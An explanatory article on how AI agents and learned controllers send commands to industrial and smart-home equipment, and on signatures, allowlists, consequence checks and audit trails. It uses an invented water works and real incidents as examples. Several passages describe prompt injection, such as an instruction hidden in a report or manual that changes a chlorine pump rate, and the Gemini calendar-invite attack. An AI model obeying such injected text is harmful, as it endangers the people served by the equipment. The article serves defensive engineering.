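# AI-issued commands to connected and industrial devices: signatures, permitted actions and audit trails

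## How does an AI system come to move a machine?

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* from NIST, the US standards institute, lists industrial control systems, building automation, transport systems and physical access control as examples. The term therefore covers both a refinery's controls and an office door lock. People and fixed programs have traditionally given the commands in these systems, but AI systems now give some of them. A language model with access to the right software can change a pump's speed, open a breaker or turn up a heater. Its command passes through several computers before anything moves, and engineers can set up most of them to check, refuse or log it.

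### A chlorine pump

An invented water works will serve as the example, and all its figures are illustrative. The works disinfects drinking water by injecting a chlorine solution into the main pipe. The stock solution holds 50 grams of chlorine per litre, water flows through the pipe at 100 cubic metres an hour, and a small dosing pump adds the solution at 2.4 litres an hour. So 50 × 2.4 = 120 grams of chlorine go into 100 cubic metres of water every hour, which is 1.2 grams per cubic metre. A gram per cubic metre is the same thing as a milligram per litre, and the formula is therefore short:

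dose (mg/L) = 50 × pump rate (L/h) ÷ water flow (m³/h)

The works has connected an AI agent to this equipment, and the agent may request a new pump rate. One morning an operator types that the chlorine reading at the outlet is a little low and asks to raise the dose from 1.2 to 1.3 mg/L. At the current flow, that requires a pump rate of 2.6 L/h.

### From the operator's sentence to the motor

The operator's sentence goes to an LLM agent, a large language model (LLM) connected to tools it can use to act. The model itself only produces text. The software around it gives it a list of tools with descriptions and checks its output for tool calls, which are pieces of text in an agreed format that name one of the tools. When the software finds a tool call, it runs the named tool.

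Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a set of message formats that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard and describes the path of a request. The model turns the user's words into a structured request, and a client library converts that request into a protocol message. A server then matches the message to a registered tool, which does the work and returns a result through the same chain.

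The message itself is simple. A sample call in the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement of its July revision contains a method ("tools/call"), the name of a tool ("search"), its arguments (a query for otters), and the name and version number of the calling software. The water works' call would have the same structure, with a tool name such as "set_pump_rate" and the argument 2.6. The format does not distinguish a look-up from a change to a town's drinking water. The calling software also supplies its own name, so that field is only a label and does not prove who sent the call.

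The application's developer decides whether a person sees the call before it runs. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them by itself. It adds that a human "should" always be able to deny a call, which in a technical specification is a recommendation. Two months before the July revision, the NSA complained that authorization in MCP is optional and that the protocol cannot enforce its own security principles.

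The tool can then send the call directly to the plant's equipment, but a more careful design puts a gateway between them to check each command before passing it on. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) proposes this arrangement for small devices. A program called the Bridge receives the model's request through MCP, checks it against a description of the device, and only then translates it into the few bytes that the device can read. The device normally checks very little and treats any message on the wire as already approved. Yang concedes that this gives up some defence in depth so that the protocol can run on cheap chips. That loss matters more in a plant than in a lamp, because a gateway checks only the commands that pass through it, and a laptop that can reach the controller by another cable bypasses it.

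The division of labour below the gateway is older than language models, and IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* describes it. Supervisory software collects readings from many controllers, shows them to operators on screens, and sends down high-level orders to start, stop or change a target value, called the setpoint. The controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors, runs a program written by an engineer, and drives the outputs. An actuator, here the dosing pump's motor, turns the controller's signal into physical change. The controller continuously compares sensor readings with the setpoint and corrects the difference.

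So the agent only changes the setpoint from 2.4 to 2.6, and the PLC continuously adjusts the motor to match. The operator or the agent then watches the chlorine analyser at the outlet to see whether 2.6 was the right setting. This makes two feedback loops, a fast one inside the controller and a slow one through the water. Even if the PLC holds the pump at exactly 2.6, the chlorine level can still be wrong.

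### The layers of a plant network

Engineers commonly describe the arrangement with the Purdue model, which sorts a plant's devices and networks into levels by how close they are to the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight other agencies, uses the version below. The right-hand column applies the model to the invented water works.

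| Level | What sits there | At the water works |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | Business and company networks | The LLM agent and the window in which the operator types |
| 3 | Supervision of the whole site, including databases of past readings | The gateway |
| 2 | Supervision of one process, including operator screens | The control-room display of flow, dose and alarms |
| 1 | Local controllers | The PLC for the dosing pump |
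| 0 | Field devices | The pump motor, flow meter and chlorine analyser |

CISA reports that predictive machine-learning models typically work at levels 0 to 3, while LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5, often on data exported from the plant. This fits the agencies' advice on architecture, which prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to the AI system and the AI system has no standing connection back in. An agent that only advises can work within such a design, but an agent that issues commands needs a path from level 4 down to level 1, through the boundary that the advice is meant to keep shut. The agencies do not forbid such a path, but anyone who builds one has to defend an inbound route into the plant.

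### Two kinds of AI that send commands

"AI control" can mean control by an LLM agent or by a learned controller, which is a machine-learning model trained to choose control values for one process without using language. CISA's definition of an AI agent is broad enough to include both, but they fail in different ways.

A learned controller for the chlorine pump might take in the water flow, the temperature and the last chlorine reading every minute and put out one number, the pump rate. It cannot read text, so nobody can change its output by sending it an e-mail. But if the works changes its water source, the readings may no longer resemble the training data, and the pump rates may get worse without any visible fault. CISA lists this problem as model drift.

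An LLM agent reads text from any source its designers allow, such as operators' messages, maintenance notes and manuals. This makes it useful for requests that nobody foresaw, but also exposes it to prompt injection, in which the agent wrongly treats text it reads as an instruction. For example, if a contractor's report contains an instruction to set the pump to 10 L/h, the agent may act on it instead of treating it as part of the report's content. CISA also points out that engineers usually build some randomness into an LLM's output, so the same request may produce different commands.

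A model can also send a wrong command without being given hostile text. Yang argues that a protocol for LLM callers has to account for calls that are correct in form but wrong in meaning. In Yang's example, a model asked to raise the temperature to 72 calls the right tool and sends a valid number, 72, but the device works in degrees Celsius. A conventional program can make the same mistake, but it makes it every time, so a tester has a fair chance of finding it before the program goes into service.

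The PLC controlling a pump can receive exactly the same bytes whether the new pump rate came from an LLM agent, a learned controller or a person at a screen.

### What a plain Modbus write contains

Those bytes are worth seeing in full. Modbus is a simple and very widespread protocol for talking to industrial controllers. Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Application Protocol Specification V1.1b* (2006) describes it as a de facto industry standard since 1979. A Modbus device presents its data as numbered registers, each holding a 16-bit number, and the manufacturer decides what each register means. Suppose that in the water works' PLC register 11 holds the pump rate in hundredths of a litre per hour. To ask for 2.6 L/h, the gateway writes 260 to that register. Over an ordinary network the whole message is twelve bytes long, here in hexadecimal (base 16):

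| Bytes | Field | Meaning here |
|---|---|---|
| 00 01 | Transaction identifier | A number for matching the reply to the request |
| 00 00 | Protocol identifier | Modbus |
| 00 06 | Length | Six more bytes follow |
| 01 | Unit identifier | Which device behind this network address |
| 06 | Function code | Write a single register |
| 00 0A | Register address | Register 11, because addresses start from zero |
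| 01 04 | Register value | 260, that is, 2.60 L/h |

The message no longer contains the unit of measurement, the operator's reason or the name of the tool. A program that gets the scale wrong by a factor of ten sends 0A 28 (2,600) in the last field, which means 26 L/h and a dose of 13 mg/L. If a program doesn't account for addresses starting from zero, it writes to the neighbouring register and changes whatever that register controls.

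No field in the message proves who sent it. According to Modbus-IDA's flow chart for this function, the receiving device checks three things before it attempts the write: whether it supports the function code, whether the register address exists, and whether the value lies between 0 and 65,535. Two bytes cannot hold a number outside that range, so the third check never fails. An engineer can program tighter limits into a particular controller, but the protocol does not supply them. The companion document, Modbus-IDA's *MODBUS Messaging on TCP/IP Implementation Guide V1.0b* (2006), describes an optional access-control module that accepts or refuses connections by network address, but an address shows only where a message claims to come from, not who wrote it. The network's error-detecting code catches accidental corruption in transit but not deliberate forgery, since a forger's message arrives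 intact. Some newer industrial protocols authenticate their senders, but a great deal of equipment uses plain Modbus.

The reply is also weak evidence of what the machine did. After a successful write, the device returns a copy of the request, which confirms only that the register now holds 260. The agent needs a sensor to tell whether the motor sped up, whether the tank still has solution in it, or whether any chlorine reached the water.

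### Why a command to a machine is unlike a software action

NIST attributes many of the differences between OT and ordinary information systems to the fact that logic running in OT acts directly on the physical world. For someone used to software, the biggest change is probably losing the ability to undo a command. An administrator can often restore a deleted file from a backup. But if the works doses at 13 mg/L for ten minutes, nearly 17 cubic metres of over-chlorinated water will have entered the pipe, and writing the old value back to the register does not correct the water already dosed.

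Timing also matters, though a tool call doesn't show it. CISA warns that AI systems may not meet the strict timing requirements of OT, and that when AI directly influences control, a problem can escalate before operators notice it. A delay in the plant can do as much harm as one in the model. If water takes ten minutes to travel from the pump to the analyser, an agent that raises the rate and checks the reading a minute later will see no change. It may conclude that the increase was too small and request another, which will already be in the pipe when the first shows up at the analyser.

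Lost replies cause a related problem. Software commonly repeats a request when no answer comes, which is harmless if the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it twice has the same result as doing it once. "Set the rate to 2.6" is idempotent, but "Raise the rate by 0.2" is not. If the reply to the second command is lost and the software retries it once, the pump goes from 2.4 to 2.8, bringing the dose to 1.4 mg/L. NSA notes that MCP does not enforce idempotency and leaves it to the people who build on the protocol, so at the water works it depends on how someone defined the tool.

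The dose formula shows that the safety of a command also depends on the state of the plant. At a flow of 100 cubic metres an hour, a pump rate of 2.6 L/h gives the 1.3 mg/L that the operator wanted. If demand falls overnight and the flow drops to 25, the same pump rate gives 5.2 mg/L, although nobody has sent a new command and every register still holds its approved value. If the flow stops, the formula gives no result, and the pump goes on pushing 130 grams of chlorine an hour into standing water. A check that looks only at the command, and not at the flow, cannot detect either danger.

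### Safety systems, interlocks and the controls above them

Long before AI sent any commands, plants had two defences against bad ones: interlocks and safety systems. An interlock is a fixed rule that blocks an action unless some condition holds. At the water works, the PLC's program might stop the dosing pump from running unless the flow meter detects moving water. A safety system is independent equipment that brings a process to a safe state whatever the normal controls do. It has its own sensors, which, as IBM describes, monitor critical limits and trigger an alarm or a shutdown. Here it could be a second chlorine analyser, wired to cut the pump's power at a fixed limit. This wiring lets the cut-off work even if the agent, the gateway and the PLC are all wrong.

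CISA says LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT, so an agent should have no way to alter the safety system. NIST lists interference with safety systems among the incidents that could endanger life, and advises operators to keep the key switches on PLCs and safety systems in the "Run" position except during programming. This protects the controller's program, but a new setpoint is ordinary data and would normally go through with the key at "Run".

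Neither defence improves the command itself. The mistaken 26 L/h command would pass the flow interlock because the water was moving. The second analyser would catch the error only after the over-dosed water reached the sensor, and the cut-off would then leave the town without chlorination until an operator took over manually. A works that relies on its safety system to correct its agent will have many shutdowns, and someone will eventually be tempted to raise the limit.

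Further controls therefore belong between the agent and the PLC. A cryptographic signature on a command lets the receiver verify which key issued it and that nobody altered it on the way. An action allowlist names the only operations and values that a sender may request, so the gateway can refuse everything else. A consequence check predicts the physical state that a command would produce. For the pump, this means calculating the dose at the current flow before releasing the new rate. An audit trail records who asked for what, the result of each check and what the pump then did, so that an investigator can later reconstruct the morning's events.

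## What goes wrong when commands to machines are automated?

Automated commands caused harm long before language models could send them, and the better-documented incidents are a fair test of the controls just listed. In some incidents an intruder gave the command, and in others the proper controller or operator gave a wrong one. A signature shows where a command came from, so it can help only against intruders, and not against all of them.

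### Intruders at the operator's screen: Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015 intruders cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. ICS-CERT, then the US government's response team for industrial control systems, published the official account, *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*. ICS-CERT helped interview staff at six Ukrainian organisations but could not independently review the technical evidence. The staff said several people had operated the breakers remotely, using either ordinary remote-administration tools or the companies' own control software. The attacks on the three companies came within 30 minutes of one another. According to Booz Allen's *When the Lights Went Out* (2016), the intruders used the operators' interface to open breakers one by one, and the outage lasted about six hours.

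The companies believed that the intruders had obtained legitimate credentials beforehand. The commands were unauthorised, but the intruders didn't have to forge them because the companies' own systems produced them in the correct format. If the control software had signed every command automatically, it would have signed these too. Signing would have stopped an intruder who had reached the network but not an operator's session. Stricter log-ins would have made the stolen credentials less useful. ICS-CERT's wide-ranging advice includes time-limited remote access controlled by an operator, and a second proof of identity that a thief can't steal in the same way as the password.

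A simple allowlist would not have helped much either, since operators have to be able to open breakers. A limit on how many breakers one session may open in an hour would have slowed the attack down. A consequence check that added up the customers about to lose power would probably have caught it, provided that the check ran somewhere the intruders could neither reach nor bypass, which is hard to ensure. The intruders also corrupted the firmware of devices that link substation equipment to the network, scheduled servers' backup power supplies to disconnect, and finally erased files on some systems, which would have destroyed any log stored there.

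### Reprogramming the safety system: Triton, 2017

In June and August 2017, attackers used the Triton malware against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how they moved from the office network through the operational technology (OT) network to the safety system, where they altered the software running in Schneider Electric's Triconex controllers. The plant escaped damage largely by luck, because bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly and the plant went automatically into a safe state. Investigators found the malware when they examined the shutdown.

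In this case, the protocol for programming the controllers required neither authentication nor encryption, according to ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), which analyses the same malware under another name. Later Triconex devices have signing, but ICS-CERT called it a stop-gap at best, because the signing certificates are stored on the engineers' programming workstation. An attacker who controls that workstation can sign a malicious program. Filtering by network address would not stop such an attacker either.

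The controllers also have a physical key switch. NIST recommends keeping such switches at "Run", which stops anyone from loading a new program. ICS-CERT gave the same advice but conceded that most plants change their processes too often to leave the key there permanently. The switch also no longer helped once the malware was in a controller, because an attacker on the safety network could then send it instructions whatever the position of the key. The FBI recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a key is at "Program", which seems an easy way to catch a key that someone forgot to turn back.

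ICS-CERT points out that a disabled safety system does no harm to a process that is otherwise running correctly. The danger comes when a bad command arrives while the safety system is disabled. At the invented water works, the second chlorine analyser cuts the pump's power at a fixed limit. If a technician made that limit adjustable over the plant network for convenience, whoever took over the agent might be able to raise the limit and then the dose. An allowlist at the gateway could block any message to the safety system, but only if the message goes through the gateway. The FBI advises keeping safety systems on isolated networks and exporting their data through a one-way link.

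### Correct commands from a false measurement: Taum Sauk, 2005

Taum Sauk, a pumped-storage power station in Missouri, pumps water up to a mountain-top reservoir and later lets it run back down through turbines. On the morning of 14 December 2005, the pumps overfilled the reservoir and its wall gave way. No intruder was involved. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) investigated, and its *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) is unusually detailed, even giving the names of variables in the controllers' code.

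A PLC was meant to stop the pumps when the water reached a set level. It calculated the level from pressure sensors near the bottom, using a fixed height for the sensors. They sat in plastic pipes along the inner slope of the dam. When the fasteners failed, the pipes bowed sideways and the sensors moved upwards. With less water above them, the sensors registered less pressure, so the PLC calculated a level that was too low. FERC estimated that the water peaked at an elevation of about 1,597.7 feet while the sensors gave 1,593.7. The lowest part of the wall was at 1,597.0. The PLC was programmed to stop the last pump only when the reading reached 1,594.0, so it correctly followed its program and kept pumping.

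A backup existed for exactly this situation. Two probes near the top were supposed to stop the pumps if they got wet. Over the preceding year the staff had weakened this backup in several ways, largely to get rid of false alarms:

- They raised the probes, until both sat higher than the lowest point of the wall.
- They added a delay, so that a probe had to stay wet for 60 seconds before it counted.
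- They changed the program so that both probes had to be wet, where either one had been enough.

The water probably reached the lower probe that morning, but the program required both probes to detect water before it would shut down the pumps. FERC calculated that with the original either-probe rule and a ten-second delay, the lower probe would still have shut them down. Some water would have gone over the wall, but at least 3.6 inches less. Investigators also found a misspelled variable name in the program for the other pump, so that pump could never have responded to the probes. The mistake did no damage because the pump had already stopped.

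The Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *2005 Upper Taum Sauk Dam Failure Case History* puts the overflow at six to seven minutes before the last pump stopped. The reservoir then emptied within 25 minutes. The flood destroyed a park superintendent's home and injured five people.

Signatures would have made no difference, because every pump command came from the right controller. An allowlist would have included pumping. A consequence check based on the same sensors would also have failed, since one more minute of pumping looks harmless at 1,593.7 feet. The check needed to compare the level with another measurement, such as the pumps' running time, which the plant had. With both pumps running, the level normally rose a foot in seven or eight minutes. On the evening before the collapse, the sensors showed a rise of one foot in 20 minutes, when it should have been about two and a half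 feet. The system recorded this but had no alarm for it. FERC thought an operator who saw such an alarm might have investigated and corrected the problem.

The staff knew the sensors were unreliable. They had seen waves go over the wall in September and found the bowed pipes in early October. They lowered the level at which the pumps stopped, checked the reservoir once a week, and postponed the repair until spring. FERC found no formal procedure for testing changes to the controllers' program, so whoever made a change decided how much to test it.

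The water works could repeat Taum Sauk on a small scale. Suppose dirt on the chlorine analyser makes it show half the true value. An agent that raises the reading to 1.3 mg/L will end up requesting 5.2 L/h, and the real dose will be 2.6 mg/L. Each request is reasonable given the reading. But a gateway can calculate the dose from the pump rate and the water flow, without the analyser. If it calculates 2.6 while the analyser shows 1.3, that is good evidence that something is wrong. The mismatch doesn't show which instrument is at fault, which is a reason for the gateway to call a person.

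### An intruder or a typing mistake: Oldsmar, 2021

On 5 February 2021, the lye setting at the drinking-water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, went from 100 to 11,000 parts per million. Water plants add small amounts of lye, a caustic chemical, to control acidity. An operator noticed the change and reversed it. Three days later the county sheriff announced a cyberattack, and within the week CISA's *Compromise of U.S. Water Treatment Facility* attributed the change to "unidentified cyber actors" who had got into the control system.

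That account has since become doubtful. In 2023 Al Braithwaite, who was city manager at the time of the incident, told a conference that it had been a "non-event", probably a mistake by the same employee who corrected it. *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (Tampa Bay Times, 2023) reports that the FBI, when journalists asked about this, said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. Braithwaite also said the FBI had concluded there was no attack, but his claim is second-hand and goes further than the FBI's own statement. The sheriff's office still had the case open. CISA later added the FBI's finding to its advisory but kept the description of intruders, so the current text supports both accounts.

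A typing mistake was also a possible explanation from the start. WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing security information, suggested that someone had meant to change 100 to 110 or 111 and failed to delete the old zeros, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* This would explain the odd size of the number, but nobody has proved it.

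Whether the operator mistyped or an intruder was using the operator's workstation hardly matters for the choice of controls. A signature from that workstation would have been valid in both cases, and an allowlist with a maximum of, say, 200 parts per million would have refused 11,000 in both. ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021) reports Braithwaite's statement at the original news conference that alarms on the water's acidity would also have alerted staff in time.

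CISA's advisory also recommends limits that no software can change, such as a chemical pump or tank too small to do serious harm. If the pump at the invented works cannot physically exceed 4 L/h, the mistaken command for 26 L/h from the previous section produces at most 2 mg/L at the normal flow. At the night-time flow of 25 cubic metres an hour, the same pump could still produce 8 mg/L, so a small pump reduces but does not remove the need for a flow-dependent check.

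Two years after the change at Oldsmar, its source was still in dispute. An audit trail that tied the change to a particular keyboard or remote connection might have settled the question in a day, though it would not have prevented the change.

### What an AI system adds

AI systems inherit all of these problems. An intruder can take over an agent's account as easily as an operator's, and a learned controller given Taum Sauk's level readings could also have kept pumping. AI also introduces errors that occur much less often, or not at all, in fixed programs. The table gives one illustrative case of each at the water works and the control most likely to catch it.

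| Error | At the water works | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value | The flow reading is missing, and the agent fills in 100 because that is the usual figure | A gateway that reads the flow meter itself and ignores the agent's figure |
| Confused unit | The agent sends 2.6 to a tool that expects millilitres per minute, and the pump slows to 0.156 L/h | A minimum as well as a maximum |
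| Drift | The works changes from river to well water, and a learned controller goes on dosing for the river | Tracking of chlorine readings over days or weeks |
| Injected instruction | A supplier's manual contains text that leads the agent to request 3.5 L/h | A person who compares the request with what the operator asked for |
| Ignorance of the plant's state | A technician has opened the dosing line for repair, and the agent restarts the pump | A local switch that the technician locks in the off position |
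| Spreading error | The agent raises the rate by 0.2 L/h every minute while it waits for the reading to move | A limit on the total change in an hour |

Invented values are hard to detect because they look normal. When a sensor fails, a conventional program often receives an error code or no data, and an engineer can decide in advance how the program should respond. A language model may instead supply a plausible number, which can't be distinguished from a measurement once it is in a tool call. These numbers may be right most of the time, which makes the problem harder to notice in testing. The remedy is to have the gateway fetch measurements from the instruments, so that the agent supplies only its request.

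Unlike the earlier examples, the unit mistake in the table makes the dose dangerously low. At 0.156 L/h, the dose falls to about 0.08 mg/L, which leaves almost no disinfectant in the water. An engineer who thinks of the allowlist as a defence against poisoning may set only an upper limit, and this command would then pass.

An injected command can also stay within the limits. A maximum of 4 L/h blocks an injected request for 10 L/h but allows one for 3.5 L/h that is correctly formatted and signed with the agent's real key. At the normal flow, this gives 1.75 mg/L instead of the 1.3 mg/L the operator wanted. Nobody at the works asked for the command, but nothing in the command shows this. The limits still matter because they cap the damage.

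Drift may produce no bad command to catch, since each output can be only slightly worse than the last. A gateway that checks commands one at a time will approve all of them. It will also approve the commands that make up a spreading error. With the ten-minute delay from the previous section, the agent will have made ten increases by the time the first shows up at the analyser, taking the pump from 2.4 to 4.4 L/h and the dose from 1.2 to 2.2 mg/L. A rule limiting each step to 0.2 L/h would have allowed every increase. An agent running a dozen pumping stations can also make the same mistake at all of them within seconds, whereas a person who misreads a unit will usually have got through only one or two stations before a colleague calls.

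All this makes the operator important as the last check, and at Oldsmar that check worked. CISA gives reasons to expect it to be less reliable once an AI system is in place. Operators who rely on the system may miss safety information that the system missed, and may lose the skill of running the plant by hand. False alarms from the AI add to their workload and distract them. False alarms can also lead staff to weaken safeguards, as they did with the backup at Taum Sauk. The misspelled variable at Taum Sauk could be found in the code, but CISA warns that the reasons for a model's decision can be hard to establish, which makes its errors hard to diagnose and correct.

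### Demonstrations and actual damage

In August 2025, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the security company SafeBreach showed in a test that a stranger could make Google's assistant Gemini operate devices in a home by putting instructions in a calendar invitation. WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the lights going out and the shutters rolling up in a Tel Aviv apartment. The researchers also switched on a boiler. *Smart home hacked using Gemini AI* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, calls the attack, which took place in a controlled test environment, the first documented evidence of manipulated AI causing real physical actions.

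The researchers had told Google in February, six months before they went public. Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) lists the company's fixes, which include software that looks for suspicious instructions and a requirement that the user confirm sensitive actions such as controlling devices. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* quotes Andy Wen, a security director at Google, as expecting the general problem to be around "for a while". The fixes seem right for this kind of failure. Gemini itself sent the commands, and the household had connected the lights and shutters for Gemini to operate, so neither a signature check nor an allowlist would have refused them. Asking for confirmation adds the missing user approval, as long as users read what they confirm.

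Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (October 2026) also reported tests on industrial equipment, in which unnamed AI models achieved all eight attack goals on an isolated test network, with people approving every physical action. This is evidence of what attackers could do with AI, but it provides little evidence of how often an agent working for the plant's owner would make a mistake.

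There is much less evidence from the field. Help Net Security also describes an intrusion that the industrial-security company Dragos reported in May 2026. The attacker used commercial AI models, mostly Anthropic's Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations, and the AI identified a water-management interface as a possible way into OT. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. Over the preceding six months, attackers elsewhere hit water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and put a British gas-turbine plant out of action for four days. By mid-October 2026, nobody had publicly attributed any of those incidents to AI.

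The lack of publicly attributed cases is only moderately reassuring, because investigators can attribute a command to an AI system only if something recorded where it came from, and a plain Modbus write doesn't include that information. A plant that lets an agent change setpoints without keeping a separate record of its requests could blame an AI-caused accident on a faulty sensor or a careless operator.

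## Where does AI already control equipment, and within what limits?

A few companies and research groups have let an AI system control real equipment and have published what it could change and what limits it had. Most of these systems are learned controllers for cooling, heating or a chemical process, usually built to save energy.

### Google's data-centre cooling

In 2016 Google began using machine learning to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres, and managers decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that this saved around 40% of the energy used for cooling. The operators learned some useful practices from the system but found that applying its recommendations took too much effort, so in 2018 Google let the system apply them itself at several sites.

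*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a cloud-based AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. It discarded any action in which it had low confidence. From the actions that met safety constraints written by the data centre's operators, it chose the one predicted to use the least energy. The local control system then checked the chosen settings against its own constraints before applying them, so a mistake in the cloud software did not go straight to the equipment.

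If the AI violated a constraint, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also switch from AI control to the site's conventional rules at any time. Google initially confined the AI to a narrow operating range, which reduced the savings. The improvement over past performance still rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These are Google's own figures, and a comparison with past performance is weaker evidence than a side-by-side trial.

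Google later ran such a trial with Trane, a building controls supplier. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a similar method on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from the results of its actions which ones earn the most reward, in this case the lowest energy use. Every five minutes the controller read 50 measurements and sent out 12 values, a mix of setpoints and on/off commands for equipment. The building's own management system could alter any of these before passing them on, and could switch safely between the AI and its normal rules. One method of comparison was to alternate days between the AI and Trane's existing rules, which kept the weather reasonably similar. The AI used about 9% less energy at one site and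 13% less at the other. These savings are smaller than the 30% but better supported.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the team trained the controller offline because letting it explore in a live building would have been expensive and unsafe. The survey describes the work as two field experiments, not a broad rollout.

It is unclear whether Google's autonomous system from 2018 is still running. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still calls Google's use of machine learning the most visible in the industry, but the 40% saving it cites comes from the programme that began in 2016. Google's current web page, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, reports how efficient its data centres were in 2025 but does not mention AI control of cooling.

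### A distillation column in Japan

ENEOS Materials uses a distillation column at its Yokkaichi chemical plant to purify butadiene, a raw material for the synthetic rubber it makes. Operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automation had not managed this. Yokogawa, a maker of industrial control systems, proposed a reinforcement-learning controller.

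The controller sets the two valve openings directly. That gives it more authority than the agent at the invented water works, which changes only a setpoint and leaves the motor to the PLC. The companies introduced direct control gradually, as Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes. They built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. Engineers retrained the controller if they could not explain its behaviour or saw no clear energy benefit. Then, for six months, operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. The controller began operating the valves itself only after that, within rule-based limits and with the existing alarms and interlocks still active.

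In January and February 2022, the AI ran the column for 35 days without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Operators could stop it and return to normal control. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, one of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The calls suggest that some operators were unsure whether they were allowed to use the stop button. A plant that relies on people to stop an AI should make clear beforehand that they do not need permission.

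Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption after almost a year of field testing. An ENEOS manager told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that it had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns and maintenance, without problems caused by the model. It works within 5% either side of the target level, and the plant would like to reduce that to about 2%. It reportedly uses about 40% less steam than manual control. All of this comes from the two companies, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage, but the controller has the longest record of continuous use among the cases here.

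### A house and a hotel

A recent home trial better illustrates how uncertain such savings can be. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested two controllers for a month each in an occupied house in Indiana. One used reinforcement learning, and the other used model predictive control, an established method that plans ahead with a mathematical model of the building. Both adjusted the thermostat setting of a heat pump.

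The learned controller used 20.9% less heating energy than a constant setting (95% confidence interval 2.6% to 38.3%), and the conventional controller used 18.1% less (4.4% to 30.9%). These intervals overlap so much that the trial does not show which controller saves more. The learned controller also kept the house cooler, which presumably explains part of its saving. The occupants reported discomfort three times during its month, once soon after it took over and twice about halfway through.

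*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for hotel air conditioning. Every five minutes, it calculates a position for the chilled-water valve of each of 104 units, but so far it only records these positions and does not apply them, which engineers call running in shadow. The team therefore claims no energy savings yet.

The limits for live operation already exist, and none of them depends on anything the controller learns:

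- Each command can move a valve by at most 10 percentage points from its last position, so opening it fully from closed takes at least 50 minutes.
- The software writes only to units whose entry in a register marks them as live.
- A unit drops back to shadow automatically if its measured rate of violations reaches 60%, which seems late.

The limit on each step would slow a run of bad commands, giving staff time to notice, but would not stop it. A similar rule did not stop the spreading error at the water works described in the previous section.

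Ali and colleagues also report why they abandoned an earlier version, which they had trained on a simulator built from the building's records. In those records, open cooling valves coincide with hot rooms because the old controller opened the valves when rooms were hot. For some units, the simulator reproduced this pattern instead of the cooling effect of opening a valve. A controller trained on such a simulator could learn to do the opposite of what is needed. The simulator at ENEOS also came from plant data, so the engineers' review there was a sensible precaution against this mistake.

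### An LLM agent that makes X-ray mirrors

LLM agents have a much shorter record with physical equipment. In one of the best-documented cases, an agent used a laboratory machine for magnetron sputtering, a process in which a plasma inside a vacuum chamber knocks atoms off a source material so that they settle on an object as a thin film. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (Penkov, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent made X-ray mirrors, each designed to have 30 pairs of ruthenium and carbon layers, with each pair 6.85 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick.

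The agent ran on Anthropic's models, first Claude Opus 5 and then Claude Fable 5.1. It controlled the machine by writing a recipe, a short program that specifies how long to deposit each material and which valves to open, and submitting it through MCP. Small motor controllers handled the exact timing of each layer. A PLC ran the vacuum system, whose state the agent could read but not change.

The connection offered 17 tools in three tiers. Twelve only read information, four validated, uploaded, started and aborted recipes, and one sent commands directly to a device. The agent's key gave it access to all except the direct-command tool. The control software that already ran the machine enforced five limits. The right-hand column gives an illustrative equivalent for the water works.

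| Limit | How it works | At the water works |
|---|---|---|
| Licence switch | Without the licence, the server for agents does not start and opens no network port | Managers switch off all agent access during a major repair |
| Key with a capability tier | The key determines which tools its holder can use | The agent's key allows it to read instruments and change the pump rate, but not to operate valves |
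| Deployment-wide ceilings | Two settings lower every key to a maximum tier for the whole installation | While new staff are training, every key can only read |
| Re-check of every command | The server compares each call with the key's tier and refuses any call above it | The gateway refuses a valve command even if the agent's software offers it as a tool |
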